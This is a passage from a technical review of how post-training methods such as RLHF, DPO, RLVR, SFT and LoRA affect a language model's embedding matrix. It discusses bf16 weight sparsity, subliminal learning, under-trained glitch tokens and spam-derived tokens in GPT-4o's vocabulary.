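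An appendix to Mukherjee and colleagues' paper allows the same check on preference training. It repeats the counts with a tolerance of $10^{-8}$, so nearly every weight must have the same value before and after training to count as unchanged.

| Model | Training | Unchanged, tolerance $10^{-5}$ | Unchanged, tolerance $10^{-8}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Tülu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
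| Eurus 7B | KTO, a preference method | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Mistral 7B | SimPO, a preference method | 91.4% | 62.6% |
| Math-Shepherd 7B | PPO on mathematics | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO on mathematics | 68.5% | 68.1% |

With the stricter tolerance, 50.4% to 87.6% of the weights are unchanged in the appendix's preference-trained models. These models come closest to RLHF, although none of them went through the original recipe of PPO with a reward model trained on human rankings.

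Even after the correction, SFT generally changes more weights than reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) applied Zhu and colleagues' measure to models trained to act as agents and again found that SFT changed considerably more weights. But the ranges overlap. Among Wu and colleagues' models, an SFT model called MiniMath kept 60.4% of its weights unchanged, while a 7-billion-parameter model trained with an RLVR algorithm called GPG kept only 46.5% unchanged.

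### Why most stored values stay the same

Mukherjee and colleagues reported that about 72% of the weights in the PRIME run were never updated, and they took this to mean that reinforcement learning works through a small subnetwork. Zhu and colleagues reject the idea that these weights had no gradient. When they raised the learning rate, the sparsity largely disappeared, which is consistent with rounding having hidden small updates. They also cite *RL's Razor* (2025), in which Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that storing the weights in 32 bits removes most of the sparsity but does not improve performance. So most of the weights that appeared unchanged did receive updates, but these were too small to record in bf16.

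Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern with three successive constraints, which they call gates. The first is a limit on how far each update can change the model's behaviour. Reinforcement learning reweights answers that the model already gives, so one step changes its output probabilities only slightly, even without an explicit KL penalty. If the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities is at most $K$, the change $\Delta W$ to any weight matrix satisfies approximately

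$$\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F \le \sqrt{2K/\mu}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries and $\mu$ is a lower bound on how strongly the probabilities respond to changes in the weights that the update touches. The bound does not apply to the embedding row of a token that never occurs, because the probabilities do not respond to that row at all.

The second gate is the model's geometry, which determines where the permitted change goes. A weight matrix stretches some input directions much more than others, and the most stretched are its principal directions. Zhu and colleagues argue that small steps from a pretrained model mostly leave these directions undisturbed. In their measurements on Qwen3 models, RLVR barely rotated the principal directions, while SFT rotated them substantially. Two preference-trained versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one trained with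 DPO and the other with SimPO, showed the same stability, so the geometric result extends to preference training.

The last gate, precision, is the bf16 rounding described earlier. Zhu and colleagues say it amplifies the pattern but doesn't cause it. Their training software keeps 32-bit master copies of the weights, so they argue that rounding alone can't explain why so many stored values stay the same.

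A rough calculation suggests that rounding explains more of the unchanged weights than they allow. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps of four updates each, at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. If a weight's 1,200 updates had random signs, it would typically move a total of $\sqrt{1200}\times10^{-6}$, or about $3.5\times10^{-5}$. A weight of 0.02 has to move $6.1\times10^{-5}$ to change its bf16 value, so about 92% of such weights would stay the same. A weight of 0.005 has to move only $1.5\times10^{-5}$, so about two thirds would change. With a mixture of weight sizes, the share of unchanged weights could therefore fall across much of the observed range, even if training kept master copies of the weights and no special geometry was involved.

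Weight size also complicates the evidence on where the changes occur. Five RLVR runs from the same model changed many of the same weights. In one attention matrix, the overlap between pairs of runs was 0.58, compared with 0.43 expected by chance. But all five runs started with the same small weights, and small weights are the easiest to change. Zhu and colleagues then rearranged or rotated the attention weights in two layers without altering what the layers compute, and the overlap there fell to chance. They read this as proof that geometry guides the updates, but the intervention also changed which positions held small weights, so an effect of weight size alone would have produced the same result.

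Training only selected weights gives somewhat better evidence for the geometric account. When Zhu and colleagues restricted RLVR on a 1.5-billion-parameter model to the half of the weights that contribute most to the principal directions, the model averaged 53.8% on four mathematics benchmarks. Training the other half gave 55.4%, and training all the weights gave 57.4%. Like the overlap measurements, these comparisons concern the attention and MLP matrices, so they do not establish whether the same geometric constraint applies to the embedding matrix.

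### Measurements of the embedding matrix itself

Wu and colleagues examined the embedding matrix. They wanted to find out why merging RLVR models works badly, so they compared models that shared a starting point. Their 7-billion-parameter models start from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and include three trained with RLVR on mathematics and two labelled as SFT, Aryabhata-1.0 and Satori-SFT-7B. They plotted the share of unchanged weights in each layer, using the $10^{-5}$ tolerance.

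The paper reports that most RLVR updates were in the transformer layers, at a fairly similar rate across depths. RLVR rarely updated the embedding matrix or the output head, and almost never changed the normalization weights. The paper also reports that SFT almost never updated the embedding matrix but changed the output head significantly.

The tolerance is unlikely to explain the embedding result. If the entries have a typical size of 0.02, as in OLMo-1B, and are roughly normally distributed, only about 8% of them are small enough for the tolerance to hide a change of one rounding step.

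The SFT finding can't hold for all the models in the paper's set, though. Only 3.2% of Aryabhata's weights were unchanged, while the input embedding matrix makes up about 7% of a model of that design. Even if every unchanged weight were in the embedding matrix, more than half of the matrix would have changed. In Satori-SFT-7B, 21.8% of the weights were unchanged, so its whole embedding matrix could be among them.

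The same arithmetic gives a tighter limit for Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT, one of the models Zhu and colleagues examined. SFT on mathematics and code left only 0.6% of the weights of Qwen3-8B-Base unchanged. The input matrix makes up about 7.6% of a Qwen3-8B model, so at least 92% of its entries must have changed if the count covered all weights. That is surprising for an untied matrix, because the training data seems unlikely to have contained more than nine tenths of the vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens.

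Weight decay may explain the large number of changed weights. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and a decay coefficient of 0.1, it would take 2,000 to 4,000 steps to shrink an unseen token's row enough to change most of its bf16 entries. The row would still point in nearly the same direction, so the number of changed weights does not show that SFT changed what the embeddings encode.

Bai and colleagues report heavy changes under reinforcement learning as well. About 98% of parameters changed in every version of Qwen3-14B they examined, with most of the shift in the embeddings and transformer layers. This is hard to reconcile with Zhu and colleagues, who found 68.3% of weights unchanged in a reinforcement-learning model built on Qwen3-14B-Base. Bai and colleagues may have compared the trained models with the released Qwen3-14B, which has had post-training of its own, instead of with its base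 model. That would make every version look heavily changed. This explanation is a guess, but until someone resolves the difference, Bai and colleagues' figure is weak evidence that reinforcement learning changed the embeddings.

### Rows that training never used

Wu and colleagues' finding that RLVR infrequently updates the embedding matrix has at least two possible explanations. Training may leave embeddings mostly unchanged even for tokens it uses, or most tokens may never have occurred in a run on mathematics. If the second explanation is right, RLHF may change more of the matrix, because its prompts cover far more of the language.

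Suppose a mathematics run uses 10,000 of 152,000 tokens and changes 30% of the entries in each of their embedding rows, a share typical of many transformer layers under RLVR. Only about 2% of the whole embedding matrix would change, so it would look almost untouched even though the rows in use had changed as readily as the rest of the model.

The output head offers a partial check, because even absent tokens receive a gradient there. Wu and colleagues still found infrequent updates to the head under RLVR, so a missing gradient can't fully explain the result for that matrix. The updates could have been negligible or cancelled each other out. SFT gives absent tokens a steadier gradient and usually uses a higher learning rate, which would fit the larger changes to its output head.

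Separating the two explanations for the embedding matrix requires measuring how much each row changed and grouping the rows by how often their tokens occurred in post-training. A model with untied embeddings, trained without weight decay, would give the clearest result.

| Token's occurrence in post-training | Expected if most tokens were simply absent | Expected if training leaves the matrix alone |
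|---|---|---|
| Never | Row identical | Row identical |
| Rarely | Small change | Almost no change |
| Often | Change similar to that of equally large weights in the layers | Almost no change |

The comparison has to match weights by size because bf16 rounding is coarser for larger weights. A typical embedding entry of 0.02 must move twice as far as a weight of 0.012 to change its bf16 value, so it could look less affected even if both moved equally. Weights saved in 32 bits would mostly remove this problem, since almost any row that training used should then show some change. If the developers applied weight decay, the test should also measure each row's direction, so that uniform shrinkage is not mistaken for learning.

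For RLVR, the count has to include the answers the model wrote during training, which developers rarely publish. The DPO stages of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 are easier to study because their training pairs are fixed and public. Both families have untied embeddings at around 8 billion parameters, and Mukherjee and colleagues have already compared the Tülu checkpoints before and after DPO. Nobody appears to have published the row-by-row comparison for either family, although it would need no new training.

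The closest precedent uses an older model and no preference training. *Reconsidering Degeneration of Token Embeddings with Definitions for Encoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) fine-tuned BART and grouped its tokens by whether they appeared in the fine-tuning data, then split those that did into frequent, medium and rare. The embeddings of frequent tokens drifted from their original positions. This shows that token frequency can affect how embeddings move, but it gives no estimate of how much RLHF would move them.

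*ToolSense* (2026) measures how far embeddings move during training in newer models, including Gemma3-4B. Its experiments add tokens to the vocabulary and train the model to generate them. In one stage of training, the added tokens' embeddings drifted 1.9 to 22.9 times as far as those of ordinary tokens, depending on the training set-up. The added tokens were targets in every example, while ordinary tokens appeared only occasionally, in users' queries. Yet the similarities between the added tokens' embeddings hardly changed, so embeddings can move a good deal and still keep their relations to one another.

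But a token's embedding may not change visibly even if the token is used often. In *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open*, Santillana (2026) used SFT to repair a 1.1-billion-parameter security model that had stopped calling external tools. Each call must start with a special token, which the model initially gave a probability between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$. After 2,202 steps, the probability was above 0.99, but the token's embedding row had a cosine similarity of 0.999996 with its old value. In the whole tied embedding matrix, 97.7% of entries did not change.

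Unseen rows can't explain that result, because the special token was a training target. Santillana attributes it to Adam steps too small to change the bf16 weights, and found clear changes in the attention weights of late layers. The result comes from one small model trained with SFT, and 32-bit master copies of the weights might have let the small steps add up. Still, the model learned to use a token very differently while the token's embedding stayed almost the same.

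## Experiments that choose which layers may change

Training could have changed the embedding row of the special token in Santillana's model, but it hardly did. Other researchers have frozen some weights and trained the rest to test whether a model needs new embeddings to behave differently. Comparing weights before and after training can't show this. A few researchers have instead tested whether new input vectors, or changes in the earliest layers, are enough on their own to change a model's behavior.

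### How LoRA works and what it leaves frozen

Most experiments of this kind use LoRA, which Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) describes as the leading method for adapting a large network through a small number of weights. LoRA replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $A$ and $B$ are two thin matrices, $r$ is the rank (the number of rows in $A$ and of columns in $B$) and $\alpha$ is a constant that sets the strength of the addition. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 65,536.

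Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$. The product $BA$ is then zero, so at first the model behaves exactly like the original. The optimizer changes only $A$ and $B$. Afterwards, the developer can add $BA$ to $W$ or keep the adapter as a separate file.

The four-token example from the discussion of gradients shows how an adapter can work around frozen embeddings. Suppose a layer receives the embedding of one token at a time and has a rank-1 adapter with $A = (0, 1)$, $B = (0.2, 0)$ and a scale of 1. The adapter multiplies $B$ by the dot product of the embedding and $A$, and adds the result to the layer's output. For "cat", with the embedding (0, 1), the dot product is 1 and the output shifts by (0.2, 0). For "the", with the embedding (1, 0), the dot product is 0 and the output doesn't change. But "dog", with the embedding (0.5, 1), gets the same shift as "cat", even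 if the word never occurred in training. The adapter shifts the output for every token whose embedding has a component along $A$, whereas a change to one embedding row affects only that token's input.

LoRA could adapt the embedding matrix too, but researchers commonly attach the adapters only to matrices inside the transformer layers. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) adapted only the attention matrices. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) and *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov, 2026) adapted both the attention and the MLP matrices. Hatami and colleagues report 14,966,784 trainable parameters for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Rank-8 adapters on the attention and MLP matrices of the model's 36 language layers have exactly that many parameters, so none were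 in the embeddings.

Thinking Machines Lab recommends adapters on all layers but does not mention the embedding matrix. Its parameter counts suggest that its adapters covered slightly more than the transformer layers. At rank 256, adapters on all the attention and MLP matrices of Llama-3.1-8B would have 0.67 billion parameters, but the published figure is 0.70 billion. One more adapter on a matrix with a row for every token would explain the difference, as well as the published counts for the attention-only and MLP-only versions. That matrix could be either the input embedding matrix or the output head, which are the same size in this model. The output head is more likely because it is an ordinary matrix multiplication, like the others that LoRA adapts. The input embeddings were therefore probably frozen, though this is an inference from arithmetic.

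If the developer keeps the adapter separate, removing it restores the original model exactly, with everything it learned in pretraining.

### Preference training with frozen embeddings

Sidahmed and colleagues compared LoRA with full training in RLHF itself. They used three sizes of PaLM 2, a language model, and Gemini Pro, which also handles images. For each task, they trained every policy against the same reward model so that differences between reward models could not affect the comparison. The largest PaLM 2 model evaluated the outputs. For harmlessness, it classified each answer to a provocative prompt as harmless or not. For helpfulness and summaries, it chose between the policy's answer and a baseline answer. For controlling a phone's interface, it classified each action as correct or not.

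The results for PaLM 2 S, the largest version they trained, were as follows.

| Task | SFT model | Full RLHF | LoRA, rank 16 | LoRA, rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers | 75.5% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 98.2% |
| Helpful answers, win rate | 50% | 63.0% | 61.3% | 57.9% |
| Reddit summaries, win rate | 50% | 87% | 86.5% | 85% |
| Message summaries, win rate | 50% | 73.2% | 75.5% | 73.1% |
| Correct interface actions | 77.7% | 81.6% | 86.4% | 77.7% |

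LoRA trained less than 0.1% of the model's parameters on these tasks. At rank 16, it either exceeded full training or came within two percentage points of it on four tasks, and beat it by almost five points on interface control. The paper's main comparison uses the best rank for each task, which slightly favours LoRA, but fixing the rank at 16 would change only the harmlessness figure among these five tasks. Rank 1 was too small for some tasks, achieving about 60% of the gain in helpfulness and none of the gain in interface control.

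LoRA did less well with the smallest PaLM 2 model, which won 31.7% of its Reddit comparisons after LoRA training and 48.4% after full training. But both methods raised its harmlessness to 96.6%, from 66.7% after SFT. Harmless behaviour seems to have been among the easiest things to teach without changing the embeddings.

Reward models trained with LoRA, which left the embeddings frozen, predicted human preferences about as well as fully trained ones. The harmlessness model agreed with the human choice in 78.7% of pairs, against 76.6% with full training, and the helpfulness model in 82.2%, against 83.2%. A reward model can recognise which of two answers people prefer only if the relevant information reaches its upper layers, so these results suggest that the embedding rows learned in pretraining already contained the distinctions between words that the models needed.

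These results concern what the models write. Sidahmed and colleagues used another language model as the judge and checked it against human opinion on 50 samples. They did not try to recover harmful content after training. If any of the harmful 24.5% of answers depended on associations in the embedding rows, those associations were still there after training, because the rows never changed.

Thinking Machines Lab obtained a similar result for RLVR on mathematics. It trained Llama-3.1-8B on the GSM8K and MATH problem sets with both LoRA and full training, and searched for the best learning rate separately for each method. LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full training even at rank 1. On DeepMath, a larger and harder set, Qwen3-8B-Base learned at almost the same pace with LoRA at various ranks as with full training. The separate searches matter because LoRA's best learning rate was about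 ten times that of full training, so a single shared rate would have put one method at a disadvantage.

It attributes this to how little information a reward contains. If an answer is simply marked right or wrong, it can teach the model at most about one bit about the reward. The run on MATH used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, which gives at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, more than enough to store that. The same reasoning should apply to RLHF and DPO, since a reward model returns one number per answer and a preference pair records one choice, though a finely graded score can contain more than one bit. The argument limits how much the model can learn about the reward but not how far the weights move, so full training may still change many weights unnecessarily.

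SFT needs more capacity because the model learns from every token of an example answer. On instruction-following and reasoning data, high-rank adapters learned as well as full training, while low-rank adapters fell behind once they ran out of capacity. Adapters on the MLP matrices also worked much better than adapters on attention alone, even at nearly equal size (0.24 billion parameters for MLP and 0.25 billion for attention). But Sidahmed and colleagues came close to full RLHF with attention adapters. The two groups used different models and measures, so it isn't clear whether preference training is less sensitive than SFT to the choice of matrices.

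### Stopping the gradient halfway

LoRA freezes the original weights at every depth, but the gradient from the task still reaches the adapters in the first layer. LoPT, a method from Shi and colleagues, stops that gradient at the middle of the network and leaves the model's forward calculation unchanged. The upper half and the output head learn from the example answers or the reward, and the lower half has a different objective.

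This objective rewards the lower half for preserving information about its input. A small extra network $g$ receives the vector $h_{\text{mid}}$ from the middle of the model and tries to reconstruct the token's embedding $h_0$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \frac{1}{d}\,\big\lVert g(h_{\text{mid}}) - h_0 \big\rVert^2$$

Here $d$ is the length of the vectors, and the loss is averaged over all token positions. The method treats $h_0$ as a fixed target, so training can't lower the loss by moving the target towards the prediction. Each training step first updates the lower half and $g$ with this loss, then updates the upper half with the task. After training, the developer discards $g$.

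LoPT is designed to protect what the model learned in pretraining, without distinguishing useful content from harmful content. If the embedding of a group's name carries an insulting association, the lower half scores better when that association can be recovered at the midpoint, so any correction has to happen in the upper half.

Shi and colleagues tested the method with SFT on four datasets and with GRPO on mathematics problems, without human feedback. On GSM8K, GRPO through the whole network raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 69.7% to 82.0%, and LoPT raised it to 82.4%. The two methods' accuracies were also within 0.4 points of each other for Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. LoPT's peak memory use during these updates was 21–24% lower.

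The differences were larger in SFT. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 69.7% to 46.6% with full training but raised it to 72.1% with LoPT. For all three models, average scores over seven benchmarks were higher with LoPT, by 1.3 to 7.2 points. Letting the gradient reach the lower half can therefore damage abilities that the developer wants to keep, at least when the training data are much narrower than those abilities.

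The experiment most directly relevant to the embeddings is a control in which Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without the reconstruction objective, so the first 14 of its 28 layers did not change. The model has untied embeddings, so no gradient reached the input embedding matrix either. The table gives the model's accuracy on GSM8K.

| Training | Before | Full training | LoPT | Lower half frozen |
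|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on MetaMathQA | 83.5% | 86.8% | 87.2% | 85.9% |
| GRPO on GSM8K | 83.5% | 88.7% | 89.1% | 87.6% |

With its lower half frozen, the model still achieved 78% of the gain from full training with GRPO and 73% with SFT. Most of the improvement in mathematics therefore required no change to the embeddings or any early layer.

The frozen version did worse than LoPT in 13 of 14 comparisons across the seven benchmarks and two kinds of training. Shi and colleagues conclude that the small reconstruction updates in the lower half are useful, but this is hard to square with their measurements. They put the lower half's relative change at about $2\times10^{-7}$, while neighbouring bf16 values differ by at least 0.39%, roughly 20,000 times as much. Unless they saved the weights in 32 bits, almost every weight in the lower half must have been identical in the two versions. When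 they added random changes of this size to the first 14 layers of the original model, its average score fell only from 71.5 to 71.0, which could easily be evaluation noise. But noise would not normally favour one method in 13 of 14 comparisons, so the gap between LoPT and the frozen version remains unexplained.

When Shi and colleagues trained the lower half to predict the next token by itself, through its own small output layer, accuracy on GSM8K fell to 43.0%, compared with 87.2% when they trained it on reconstruction. The upper half continued to learn the task in both cases. Changing early layers can change a model's behaviour, but training them on next-token prediction here mostly destroyed abilities that the upper half depended on.

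### Learned input vectors

Prompt tuning freezes the entire model, including its token embeddings, and trains a few extra vectors that go in front of the embeddings of the text. The model processes these vectors as if they were the embeddings of additional words. The method can show how much trained input vectors alone can control the model's behaviour.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Aligner*, tried ordinary prompt tuning many times but could not get meaningful answers from it. They then developed a stronger version, in which every layer of the frozen model attends directly to the same learned vector. A trained number, called a gate, sets how much the vector contributes in each layer. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, one vector and its gates have about 5,000 parameters, compared with 4 million for a typical LoRA adapter.

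They trained this vector with DPO on 160,000 samples from PKU-Beaver, a dataset of safety preferences. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated the resulting answers about as safe as those from a LoRA adapter, although the two differed in some categories. In a separate test of instruction following after SFT, the single vector won 20 comparisons against LoRA, lost 26 and tied 34. With ten vectors, the result was 26 wins, 25 losses and 29 ties. The single vector did worse with the 13-billion-parameter model, winning 16 comparisons and losing 31.

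Zhou and colleagues infer that a language model handles the form of its answers largely separately from its knowledge, and they provisionally treat safety as part of form. Their result at least shows that about 5,000 numbers can redirect a model towards safer answers without removing anything, because setting the gates to zero would restore the original model, including any unsafe answers it gave.

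The vector in *Aligner* differs from an input embedding, though, because every layer can use it unchanged, while an input embedding affects higher layers only through the layers below them. Ordinary prompt tuning failed when the same researchers tried it, so the result doesn't show that training the embedding matrix alone could make a model safer.

### Changes in the earliest layers

Some of the evidence on early layers comes from subliminal learning, the transfer of a trait from one language model to another through training data with no visible connection to the trait. For example, a teacher model instructed to love cats writes lists of numbers, and a student model trained only on those numbers becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

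Nief and colleagues reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using SFT with LoRA. In one set-up, the student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9% before training. The student had trained with Qwen's standard system prompt, an opening instruction that includes the model's name. When the researchers tested it without this prompt, the share fell to 12.9%.

They then switched parts of the trained adapter on and off while the model wrote its answers. The effect returned when they activated only the MLP adapters in the first half of the layers at the positions of the name "Qwen". It disappeared when they activated everything except those adapters at those positions. The embedding rows for the name were frozen throughout. The name acquired a new function because the lower layers had learned to respond to those rows by adding a new signal to the residual stream.

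The adapters covered every layer during training, so this experiment locates the effect but doesn't show that training the early layers alone would produce it. According to Nief and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) traced the training signal to the tokens on which the teacher and the student would have predicted differently. Masking those tokens during training eliminated the transfer. That finding identifies which parts of the data matter, but not which layers have to change.

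Hatami and colleagues tested a single early layer in a model that handles both images and text. A teacher model that preferred pictures of pandas counted geometric shapes in unrelated images and wrote numbers from a range that depended on the count. A student trained on these numbers chose the panda in 40.4% of tests, compared with 30.5% for a control student trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. This 9.9-point difference was the largest in the study's animal experiments. When the researchers trained only the first language layer, the student chose the panda 2.6 percentage points less often than its control.

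The first layer was not enough in this case, but one failure with one animal is limited evidence. At the same rank, a single layer would also have only 1/36 of the trainable weights, so a larger adapter or a different learning rate might have changed the result.

The layers that matter may also depend on how the teacher acquired its trait. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) gave the teacher a bias by adding a fixed vector to its residual stream in a chosen range of layers. The student's internal vectors then shifted most in the same layers, even when the researchers moved the range higher up. The trait was therefore not tied to early layers in those experiments.

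Researchers also disagree about whether subliminal learning needs LoRA. Nief and colleagues found that it vanished when they trained all the weights, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that it required both low-rank training and an adaptive optimizer such as Adam. But *Subliminal Steering* and *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), which used the small base model Pythia-160M, both report subliminal learning when all the weights are trained. Both also report it with plain gradient descent, though in *Subliminal Steering* this required a thorough search for suitable settings.

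If the transfer that Nief and colleagues studied occurs only with LoRA, it may be concentrated in the lower MLPs because of the low-rank constraint, and full RLHF might distribute a change differently. None of the subliminal-learning experiments described here used preference training on the student. But they do show that a model can acquire a new preference while its embedding matrix is frozen, as the LoRA students did.

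### What freezing leaves untested

None of these experiments freezes the embedding matrix alone. LoRA also restricts the changes in every other matrix, the control for LoPT froze half of the layers, and *Aligner* froze the whole model. If such a method falls short of full training, the frozen embeddings may therefore not be the cause. A match with full training supports a much firmer conclusion, because the model evidently reached the same behaviour without new embeddings. Such matches occurred often enough, in both RLHF and RLVR, to conclude that changing a model's behaviour often doesn't require updating its embeddings.

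Updating the embeddings can still be useful, because a transformer layer can only use distinctions that are present in its input. If two tokens had identical embedding rows, no later layer could tell them apart in the same position of the same text. Pretraining gives common words clearly different rows, but it may leave the rows of very rare tokens almost untrained, and a token that a developer adds afterwards has no pretrained row at all. Training the embeddings can repair the under-trained rows and learn rows for the new tokens.

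Freezing the embedding matrix also guarantees that any unwanted association in its rows will survive, whereas updating the rows at least makes removal possible. The scores of LoRA models can't show whether preference training would actually remove the association. A direct test would start from one untied model and run the same preference training with all weights trainable, with only the embedding matrix frozen, and with only the embedding matrix trainable. The model must be untied because freezing a tied matrix would also freeze the output head. The researchers would then have to compare how the three models behave and how easily someone could recover the unwanted association from each.

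## Leftover vocabulary in released models

The vocabularies of released models contain problem tokens left over from pretraining, which offer another way to check whether post-training repairs the embedding matrix. Some tokens almost never occurred in the pretraining text, and their embedding rows never acquired a proper meaning. Others come from spam, pornography and similar material that occurred more often than the developers would have wanted. Both kinds persist in post-trained models, although the evidence on the second kind is much weaker.

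### How a token can miss its training

Developers build the tokenizer separately from the model, often from a smaller collection of text. Most use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single bytes and repeatedly joins the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token. After enough rounds, a frequent long string becomes a single token. If developers then leave the source of that string out of the pretraining text, the model's embedding matrix has a row for a token that never appears in pretraining.

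A single document can be enough to leave an unused token in a model's vocabulary. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) traced several tokens of StarCoder2, a family of code models, to single files in the public data used to train its tokenizer. One file repeated a long run of "Lorem ipsum" to show how long a Java variable name can be, and another listed Wordle solutions in Swiss German dialects. BPE also leaves fragments in the vocabulary because it keeps the shorter tokens that it merges into longer ones. For example, GPT-2's vocabulary contains "TheNitrome", which rarely occurs except inside the longer token "TheNitromeFan".

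The best-known case is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that became one token in GPT-2's vocabulary. In 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins described a group of tokens, soon known as glitch tokens, that lay near the centre of the embedding space in GPT-2 and GPT-3 and that the models could not repeat correctly. Land and Bartolo later confirmed that "SolidGoldMagikarp" was under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2, which use GPT-2's tokenizer but were trained on different text. It did not meet their threshold in GPT-2 itself.

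### Finding under-trained tokens in the weights

Land and Bartolo developed a method for finding such tokens mostly from the weights. In an untied model, they look for rows with small norms in the input matrix, since the row for a token absent from the training data either stays at its small initial value or shrinks through weight decay.

In a tied model they rely on the output side, where tokens that are never the correct answer all get similar pushes away from the model's typical hidden vector, so their rows end up pointing in much the same direction. The method averages the rows of some tokens that are certainly unused, such as reserved ones, and measures how far each other row points away from that average:

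$$u_{\text{ref}} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i\in T} U_i, \qquad d_v = 1 - \frac{U_v\cdot u_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert U_v\rVert\,\lVert u_{\text{ref}}\rVert}$$

Here $T$ is the set of unused tokens, $U_v$ is the output row of token $v$, and a small $d_v$ marks $v$ as a suspect. The method then tests the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary with three prompts that repeat the token many times. After such a prompt, the model is almost certain to predict a normal token again. If the token's probability stays below 1% on all three prompts, the method counts it as confirmed.

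Land and Bartolo could check the measures against training data for OLMo v1.7, because its developers could supply the number of times each token occurred. The measures tracked those counts across ten orders of magnitude. Land and Bartolo also prompted the model with all 49,575 testable tokens. Of the 191 that failed, 175 were among the 993 the measures had ranked most suspicious.

| Model | Source of the tokenizer | Confirmed tokens, of those tested |
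|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Its own | 67 of 999 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Built on the model's own training corpus | 10 of 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 178 of 993 |
| Llama 3 70B | OpenAI's, extended | 462 of 2,540 |
| Qwen1.5 72B Chat | OpenAI's, extended | 2,047 of 2,968 |

The counts fit the explanation that under-trained tokens appear when a tokenizer and its model are trained on different text. GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer and model were trained on the same corpus, has very few such tokens, while OLMo, which uses nearly the same vocabulary but was trained on other data, has many more.

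Land and Bartolo's results show that many such tokens remain after post-training. More than two thirds of the candidates in Qwen1.5 72B Chat failed the test. The results do not measure how many such tokens post-training repairs, because Land and Bartolo did not compare a base model with its own instruct version. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 had somewhat more failures than the 72B Chat model, 2,450, but the two models differ in size, and size alone can make a large difference. Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B have the same vocabulary, but Gemma 2B had 3,161 confirmed tokens and Gemma 7B only 800.

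Commercial chat models had the same problem. Land and Bartolo asked them to reformat a list of "passwords" made of suspect tokens and to copy each one exactly. All the OpenAI models older than GPT-4o failed on many of the tokens, and some then could not distinguish their wrong copy from the original. Claude 2.1 also failed on some, while the Claude 3 models, which have a different tokenizer, did not.

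This is expected given how gradients reach the embedding matrix, since a string too rare for pretraining is unlikely to appear in a much smaller set of preference data. But an under-trained row learned little from pretraining, so its survival is better evidence of how far post-training reaches than of whether harmful content persists.

### Spam phrases in OpenAI's vocabulary

The vocabulary that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o contains harmful or at least unwanted content. For *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had Chinese speakers label its long Chinese tokens with the help of search results. Of roughly 1,660 tokens with three or more Chinese characters, they classed 773 (46.6%) as polluted, including 459 from online gambling and 219 from pornography. The 23% given in the paper's abstract matches a wider set of 3,920 tokens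 with two or more characters. GPT-4's older vocabulary had no such polluted tokens.

They then fine-tuned a language model to label tokens in other vocabularies. It flagged 48 tokens in the vocabulary shared by Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, and one in the vocabulary of the first two Gemma generations. The labels are broad, since the Qwen list includes a mainstream streaming service and the popular game Honor of Kings.

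OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly repeated 96.0% of normal Chinese tokens but only 54.2% of polluted ones. It correctly explained 88.0% of the normal tokens and 43.7% of the polluted ones. GPT-4.1 had nearly the same gaps. GPT-4-turbo, whose older vocabulary splits the polluted phrases into smaller, more familiar tokens, repeated all of them.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the phrases were common in pretraining but absent from later training. Spam pages list many such phrases one after another, so a model trained on them would learn to associate the phrases. If post-training left those associations unchanged, a polluted token in the prompt should tend to make the model produce other polluted tokens, which is the behaviour they describe. That would be a direct example of unwanted content outlasting RLHF. However, they present this explanation as an assumption, and their support for it is one news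 page, from the public corpus mC4, that contains a gambling phrase 67 times. OpenAI could also have built its tokenizer on unfiltered text and removed most of the spam before pretraining, in which case the model would fail because it had barely seen the tokens.

Their estimate of the amount of spam doesn't show which of these explanations is right. It relies on a token's position in the vocabulary, which indicates roughly how common the token was because BPE tends to create frequent tokens first. On mC4, they estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese text was polluted, against a measured 2.14%. For GPT-4o, they infer that pages related to one adult-film performer, whose name is a single token, made up about 0.5% of the Chinese training text. But a token's position reflects the text used to build the tokenizer, and the text used to train the model may have been cleaner.

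### What the gpt-oss embeddings reveal

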